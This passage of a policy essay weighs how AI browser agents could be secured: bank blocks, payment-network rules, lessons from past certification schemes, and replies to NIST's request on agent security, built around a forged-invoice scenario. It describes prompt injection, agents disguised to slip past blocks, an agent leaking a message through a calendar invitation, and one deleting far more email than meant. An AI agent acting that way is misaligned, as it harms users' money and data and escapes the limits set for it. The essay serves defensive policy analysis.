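Blocks also work best against agents that identify themselves, so a bank that blocked all of those would encourage developers to disguise their agents. The bank would have more influence on security if it admitted agents that met published conditions and removed those that broke them.

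Customers may also bear more of the loss. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, examines Regulation E, the American rule on unauthorised electronic transfers. The rule limits a customer's losses, but usually not when she gave someone else the means to use her account. A bank could argue that she did this by sharing her password with an agent. If a hidden instruction caused the transfer, she could answer that a criminal made it without her authority. The rule predates agents and doesn't clearly settle this dispute.

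Beliūnas reports that some of the banks blocking agents are helping to design Meta's official route into accounts. Those banks could set sensible security conditions, or conditions that suit themselves and Meta but shut out smaller agents.

### Payment networks

Visa and Mastercard have started building rules for purchases by agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, requires agents to register and be verified before they can pay. Agents receive tokens instead of card numbers, and a token can carry limits the customer has set. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, lets an agent sign its requests so shops can tell it from an unknown bot.

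A network could revoke an agent's registration, and every participating shop would then stop accepting its tokens. That would be a serious penalty for a company that sells a shopping agent. But an agent in a signed-in browser can avoid the system by using a card already saved on the shop's website. Payment rules also don't protect someone whose agent leaks her emails.

| Gatekeeper | Strongest sanction | How an agent maker could escape it | The gatekeeper's own interest |
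|---|---|---|---|
| Extension store | Disable the extension for all its users | Sell a separate browser or a cloud agent | Google has an agent in Chrome |
| Operating system | Stop an app from running | Run the agent on the maker's servers | Apple, Google and Microsoft have their own assistants |
| Bank or shop | Refuse the agent on one site | Make the agent look like the customer | Deposits, sales, and sometimes its own agent |
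| Payment network | Revoke the agent's tokens at every participating shop | Use a saved card | Fees from more agent purchases |

### What earlier certification schemes achieved

Certification can do harm if the certificate is easy to get. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) checked sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of website privacy seals, against ratings from SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor downloaded sites' programs and signed up with new email addresses to see how much spam followed. In a sample of more than half a million popular sites, about 5% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

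Edelman attributes the difference to adverse selection. A seal helps a dubious site much more than one people already trust, so an issuer that checks very little attracts dubious sites. Sites certified by BBBOnLine, which had stricter requirements, didn't show the same problem. SiteAdvisor looked for spam and unwanted software rather than the privacy practices that TRUSTe certified, but visitors probably didn't make that distinction.

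More direct evidence of weak checking came in 2014, when the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case. The same law would apply to a certifier that skipped its quarterly tests of an agent.

PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards, has stronger enforcement. The card companies make banks responsible for their merchants' compliance, and the banks write the requirements into their contracts with merchants. A business that breaks the rules can face penalties and, in principle, lose the ability to accept cards.

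Even so, companies often let their compliance lapse. Verizon, whose staff assess businesses against PCI DSS, checked between annual assessments whether businesses were still fully compliant. The fully compliant share fell from 55.4% in 2016 to 27.9% in 2019, then rose to 43.4% in 2020. These were Verizon's own clients, so other businesses may have done better or worse. The figures still show that an annual certificate can be a poor guide to compliance between assessments.

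The payment processor Heartland passed an assessment in 2008, before it discovered that criminals had stolen data from about 130 million cards. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies in March 2009 and restored it within about two months, after a new assessment. Heartland kept processing payments throughout. It later agreed to pay up to $60 million to settle claims from banks that issued Visa cards, and this settlement probably hurt it more than the delisting did.

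Card networks had better results when they changed who paid for fraud. From October 2015, if a stolen card number was used on a counterfeit card in an American shop, the loss generally fell on whichever side hadn't adopted chip technology. Visa reported that by the end of 2018 counterfeit fraud had fallen 76% at shops that had upgraded. That figure leaves out shops without chip readers, and some criminals moved to online fraud. But shops could see which step would protect them from liability. Networks could use the same approach for agents, for example by making operators pay for purchases their agents make without a valid record of the customer's approval.

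Common Criteria, the international system behind the NIAP browser profile, relies on laboratories that product makers usually choose and pay. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson examined two card terminals widely used in Britain. The researchers could tap data from one with a bent paperclip, although the banking industry had described the terminals as evaluated under Common Criteria. The public couldn't see the evaluation reports, and the British authority responsible for Common Criteria certificates hadn't certified the devices.

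Products with genuine certificates can have serious flaws too. In 2017 researchers found that Infineon security chips, some with high-level Common Criteria certificates, had been generating guessable keys for years. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. A certifier of agents would need a quick way to withdraw or amend certificates, because researchers find new attacks on agents far more often than they find flaws like this one.

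Consumer labels are meant to influence buyers directly. Singapore has run a four-level labelling scheme for internet-connected devices since 2020. For the first two levels, the maker declares that it has met requirements such as avoiding shared default passwords. The third and fourth require laboratory tests, and at the fourth the testers try to break in. Buyers can therefore see how much checking a product has had. Wi-Fi routers must have at least the first level to be sold in Singapore, and other countries, including Finland and Germany, recognise the labels. These features give makers good reasons to take part, but counting labelled products doesn't tell us whether criminals break into fewer of them.

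The US Cyber Trust Mark, a similar but voluntary label, stalled before it reached shops. The Federal Communications Commission approved the scheme in March 2024 and later chose UL Solutions, a testing company, as its lead administrator. In 2025 the commission began investigating UL's links to China, and UL withdrew that December. A presidential order had called for the government to buy only labelled devices from 2027, which would have given makers a strong incentive to seek the label. But the scheme depended on a single lead administrator and had no replacement ready.

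AIUC's co-founder Kvist prefers a different precedent, telling Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, buys most of its test cars from dealers and publishes the results even if the maker objects. When it introduced a harder test in 2012, only three of the first 11 cars earned one of the top two ratings. Makers redesigned their cars, but some strengthened only the driver's side, the side the institute tested. In 2016 it tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating.

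AIUC-1 differs in that a vendor with a weak agent can choose not to apply. An insurer-funded laboratory could buy subscriptions to the main AI browsers, attack them all with methods it kept secret and changed often, and publish the results for each named product. It wouldn't need the makers' permission. Roesner and Kohlbrenner compared seven products in this way with a few test websites, but a laboratory would need far more attacks to produce ratings that insurers could use.

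## Are dedicated standards needed, or would existing rules do?

A laboratory that published ratings might embarrass the makers of weak agents, but it couldn't force them to change anything. The people who build, sell and study agents disagree about who should be able to force changes, and under what rules. Many of them set out their views in March 2026 in reply to NIST's request for information on agent security. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a Technology Policy Institute overview, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted more than 80 substantive replies. Most of the filings they list came from companies and trade associations. The list includes Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity, which all sold AI browsers at the time, but not Apple, Mozilla or Brave.

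### A forged invoice

Suppose a user tells an AI browser to pay the roofer's bill in her email. She owes Marsh Roofing £640 for the work, but a criminal who has heard about the job has sent her an invoice in the company's name with his own account number on it. The browser finds the fake invoice, opens her bank's website, where she is signed in, and enters the amount and the criminal's account number.

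The invoice contains no hidden instructions. The user asked the agent to pay it, so even an agent that ignored all hidden instructions would send the money to the criminal. The table shows how various rules would have worked.

| Rule | Would it have stopped the payment? |
|---|---|
| The agent must ignore instructions in untrusted content | No. The false account number is data, not an instruction. |
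| The agent must prove who it works for | No. The user really did ask it to pay. |
| The software must log each action | No, though the log might help her dispute the payment. |
| The software must check origins before data moves between sites | It would pause, but it would also pause for a genuine invoice. |
| The user must approve the amount and recipient | Only if she notices the wrong account number |
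| The bank must compare the payee's name with the name on the account | Probably, if the names differ and she sees the warning |
| The agent may pay only accounts the user has saved herself | Yes, unless she saves the criminal's account |

The last rule applies a suggestion in the reply from Anthropic (2026), which sells Claude and its Chrome extension. Anthropic says an agent that makes payments may not need to be able to pay just anyone. If the user had paid Marsh Roofing before, the agent would use the saved account number and ignore the one on the invoice. Otherwise it would stop, and she would have to add the account herself, ideally after phoning the company on a number she didn't get from the invoice. The agent must not be able to edit the list of saved accounts.

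British banks already check whether the recipient's name matches the account before most payments to new recipients, and banks in the euro area have had to offer such checks since October 2025. But these checks rely on a person reading the warning when the names don't match, and an agent might click past it.

Identity rules do little in this case. The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* describes the most urgent risks as failures of trust, because services often can't verify who authorised an agent. But the bank could verify who authorised the agent here and still pay the criminal.

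### Binding standards written for agents

The argument for new binding rules has three premises. The first is that agents fail in ways that ordinary software doesn't. The reply from a Washington think tank, *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), explains that programmers can trace a flaw in ordinary software to particular lines of code, fix it and test the fix. An agent's behaviour comes from billions of learned parameters, so even after retraining, its developer can't easily confirm that a weakness is gone.

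The second premise is that existing rules don't cover some of these failures. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. She means only that person's emails from the last month, but the agent deletes everything in both groups. The agent has permission to delete emails, and no one has attacked it, so NIST's older definition of a security incident doesn't clearly apply.

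The third premise is that makers won't solve the problem on their own. In Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn*, Roesner says that competitive pressure is leading companies to release these browsers before anyone has worked out how to make them safe.

Many respondents accept the first two premises, but few conclude that the law should impose standards. None of the ten themes that Wallsten and Oh Lam identify is a call for binding rules. This may be partly because of who replied and because they were addressing NIST, which has no power to impose rules on companies.

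Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) comes closest to such a call. It recommends assessing agents before deployment, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft systems. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each task five times. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but reliability improved only slightly. An airline's agent that approves the same refund request three times out of five would be a security problem even without an attacker. Newer models may be more consistent, but in these tests, newer models weren't always more reliable.

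Anthropic objects that any specific technical requirement could be too narrow to be widely useful or too broad to have much effect. The comparison with aircraft is also imperfect, because aviation standards are written for software that responds the same way every time, which language models don't do.

A law could avoid much of this problem by requiring results instead of designs. CCIA's *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026) recommend this approach and also use aviation as a model, citing its move towards performance-based rules. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google and Amazon, wants governments to rely on existing laws first. But a rule that an agent may not pay an account the user hasn't saved would fit its approach, because the maker could still choose any model and design.

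The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already requires products to achieve certain security results, but assessors have no agreed test for whether an AI browser achieves them. Binding rules are therefore easiest to justify where the result is a plain yes or no, as with the rule on saved accounts. That rule would have stopped the forged invoice whichever browser the user had chosen, but a law aimed only at agents' tendency to follow instructions in the text they read would not have.

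### Extending the rules that exist

Most respondents who addressed the question want NIST to add to its existing frameworks. Wallsten and Oh Lam call this the most common position and name Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and several trade associations among its supporters. NIST's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting.

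Supporters argue that the damage depends more on what the agent can reach than on whether an attack fools the model. Anthropic says the failure is the same whether a fooled agent is in a sandbox or can read a user's files and stored passwords, but the consequences differ. Least privilege, isolation and logging are old ways to limit those consequences. Perplexity, which sells the Comet browser, was among those that asked for ordinary code to enforce such limits.

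Amazon and Microsoft have a commercial reason to prefer this route. They sell cloud services to federal agencies and have already built products and compliance teams around NIST's controls. But ACT | The App Association (2026), which speaks for small developers, also opposes a separate framework, because following two sets of rules costs more than following one. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of the association's funding, so its position isn't entirely independent of large companies.

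The older controls, however, limit an agent's access but don't ensure that it uses that access sensibly. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that can't send email but passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation's description. Another agent can't open the personnel system but works out people's salaries from budgets and offer letters it is allowed to read. An agent that pays the forged invoice also has all the permissions it needs.

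Supporters can answer that the permission was too broad. Least privilege could mean access to one function with a short list of recipients, rather than to the whole bank account. This would stop the payment without any new principle, but someone would have to spell out those limits. Otherwise, a maker could argue that a bill-paying agent must be able to pay any bill. Anthropic acknowledges that some protocols that agents use don't yet support such narrow permissions.

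The European standards body ETSI first included AI browsers in the scope of its browser standard, then excluded them. The risk in extending an older standard is that a committee can leave out the difficult part and still publish something useful for everyone else. Extension would work better if committees wrote the requirements they could already test and openly listed what was missing.

### Waiting for better defences

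In its reply, Anthropic asks governments to hold off on mandating designs. It argues that no one knows which kinds of agent will prove most useful or easiest to secure, so detailed rules could lock in the wrong design. But it wants NIST to develop shared definitions and tests, and suggests building measurement into regulation where appropriate.

A standard written in March, for example, might well have required the user to approve every action. In a later experiment by Anthropic, most testers approved a dangerous command, which suggests that such a rule would have given users little protection.

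Bad rules, even voluntary ones, can also be hard to remove. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to treat a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to write it into their requirements. Makers would then have reason to keep producing the required evidence even after better defences appeared. Paperwork can easily replace protection, as happened with privacy seals and lapsed card-security assessments.

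But waiting is also risky, because people already use these products. Anthropic itself writes that companies are building the infrastructure for agents before attackers with strong financial motives have tested it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from a group funded by leading AI developers, also describes the field as immature, but cites this as a reason for rigorous guidance.

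The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, proposes a middle course of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision before wider release. Regulators could use them to test a payment rule on real agents and see how often it blocks payment of genuine bills. But companies usually join a sandbox to get relief from a rule or certainty about it, and the United States has few rules for agents.

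The case for waiting is much stronger for some requirements than for others. Researchers may well find better ways to detect planted instructions next year, but their findings are unlikely to remove the need for a stop button or for limits on agents paying strangers. If governments wait on those requirements too, the user with the forged invoice has only the protection her browser's maker chose to provide.

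### Holding AI browsers back

Kohlbrenner would rather see the products delayed. "Browser agents aren't ready for the public," he said in a statement quoted by Live Science. He argues that even fairly knowledgeable users shouldn't trust an agent in a browser that holds their email and bank logins, though he thinks agents may become safe enough in time. Several of the products have changed since he and Roesner tested them.

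Gartner, which sells research and advice to companies, had already gone further in December 2025. Its analysts wrote that companies "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's concerns, which include prompt injection, stolen logins, expensive mistaken purchases, and employees who tell the browser to complete their security training for them.

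Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls a blanket ban futile because employees already use these tools throughout their companies. That suggests some employees would evade a ban, but it could still have some effect. A company can block an AI browser on the computers that hold its customer records, even if some employees use one on their phones. A ban for the general public would be much harder to enforce because Chrome now includes an agent.

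Keeping useful products from people also has a downside. Hayum and colleagues worry that adoption will either stall because of excessive caution or grow too fast until a serious breach forces a sudden correction. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, expects people and businesses to adopt agents more readily once makers deal with the security problems. If so, a delay that led to better security might hurt makers less than they fear.

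Anthropic prefers to release products in stages. It first gave its Claude in Chrome extension to about a thousand Max plan subscribers, used what it learned to build safeguards, and then opened it to all paying users. This probably exposed fewer people to early flaws, but Anthropic alone decided when the product was ready for the next stage. A standard could set conditions for that decision, such as requiring an agent to pass an outside test before it may make payments.

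Keeping the agent off the market would have stopped it from paying the forged invoice, but the user might then have paid it herself, since criminals designed this fraud to fool people. An agent that can pay only saved accounts could be safer than a person in a hurry, so a complete ban might remove a useful protection.

### Making the organisation that uses the agent responsible

Two companies can face very different risks from the same model if one lets it summarise public reports and the other lets it move money. Hayum and colleagues list ten factors that affect the risk, including the agent's sources of information, its permissions and whether anyone can reverse its actions. They conclude that no single configuration suits everyone. The organisation that deploys an agent usually knows these details best, so on this view it should be responsible for the agent's security.

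The Princeton researchers recommend that deployers set minimum reliability levels an agent must meet before it leaves testing, and check again at regular intervals. They would require higher reliability from an agent that acts alone than from one whose work a person reviews. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten could be useful when a person checks its work but dangerous when no one does. Docusign, which sells software for signing contracts, gave NIST the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without human review.

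For companies, this approach deals well with the forged invoice. Many accounts departments already keep a list of approved suppliers and phone a supplier before changing its bank details. A company could give its agent the same list and let only staff change it. Existing accounting rules would provide most of the protection, as long as someone applied them to the agent.

Deployers can't assess every risk themselves, though. Anthropic says organisations in regulated industries lack standard ways to measure how vulnerable an agent is to prompt injection when they use it. A hospital can decide which records an agent may open, but it can't easily find out how often a vendor's model follows hidden instructions. For that, it would need test results from the maker or an independent laboratory.

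The position is weakest for people at home. Someone who downloads an AI browser is its deployer, but she has no security team and may never open the settings. ACT's policy principles suggest a better division of work, with incentives for those who have the knowledge and ability to reduce a risk. For a home user's payments, those are mainly the browser maker and the bank. So a duty on deployers can complement product rules for businesses, but it can't replace them for consumers.

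### Costs for small and open-source makers

Certification costs a small browser maker much more per user than a large one. If an assessment cost £100,000, that would be £10 per user for a browser with 10,000 users, but a tenth of a penny per user for one with 100 million. Volunteers who give their browser away may have no income to pay for an assessment.

ACT's example is the US defence department's cybersecurity certification. It cites a February 2026 Reuters report that high costs, too few auditors and uncertainty about the rules have led some small suppliers to consider leaving the defence industry. The scheme covers how suppliers handle government information, so the costs for a browser would differ, but there would probably be too few qualified assessors for agents too.

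To avoid this, ACT proposes a basic set of practices for most developers and stricter ones for agents with more power to act. This is better than an exemption based on a company's size, because a small browser that can pay bills puts each user's money at as much risk as Chrome does. An open-source browser that only summarises pages would only have to follow the basic practices.

The burden of a standard depends as much on the kind of test as on the number of requirements. A volunteer could check the saved-accounts rule in an afternoon by setting up a fake bank page and asking the agent to pay a new recipient. Measuring resistance to a skilled attacker takes specialists and thousands of attempts. CCIA wants the government to support free testing tools, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, partly to help smaller companies. A public collection of agent tests, like the one browser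 makers share for web standards, would lower costs for everyone. The EU's exception for open-source makers who publish their documentation also helps, but a small company with a closed product can't use it.

### Whether security rules could shut out rivals

A security standard can favour the company whose design it adopts. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, recommended isolating agents in virtual machines rather than containers, because containers share the core of the computer's operating system. Virtual machines may well be safer, but a standard that required them would favour companies already using them and might rule out another design that was just as safe.

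Identity standards carry the same risk. Okta, which sells systems for managing logins, wants each agent to have its own digital identity. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed an agent naming system based on domain names. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever approach NIST chooses could become the default that every other company has to build on.

They don't think large companies can currently capture the rules, because the replies came from many parts of the industry and no part is concentrated enough for one company to dominate. This is less reassuring for browsers, because few companies make the engines and Google controls Chrome's extension store.

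Anthropic worries that companies that sit between agents and websites could block or charge every agent that identifies itself. It argues that each website's owner should decide whether to do so. Anthropic has a stake in this, since its agents need access to websites. It also asks NIST to recognise standards from industry-backed foundations, including the one that now looks after its Model Context Protocol.

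Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity shows how easily a shop can mix security complaints with commercial ones. With a standard security test, a shop could cite a failure only if the agent had actually failed, so customers could tell whether the shop was restricting the agent for safety or commercial reasons.

Rival companies also need to share information about attacks. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants American competition authorities to protect companies that work together on AI security. A 2014 policy statement already reassures companies that share technical information about threats, but its examples are mainly things like malicious web addresses and the digital fingerprints of harmful files. The institute would add prompt injection patterns. The protection should probably cover only information sharing. If it also covered joint decisions about which agents to admit, the largest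 companies could agree to exclude a smaller rival and justify it as a security measure.
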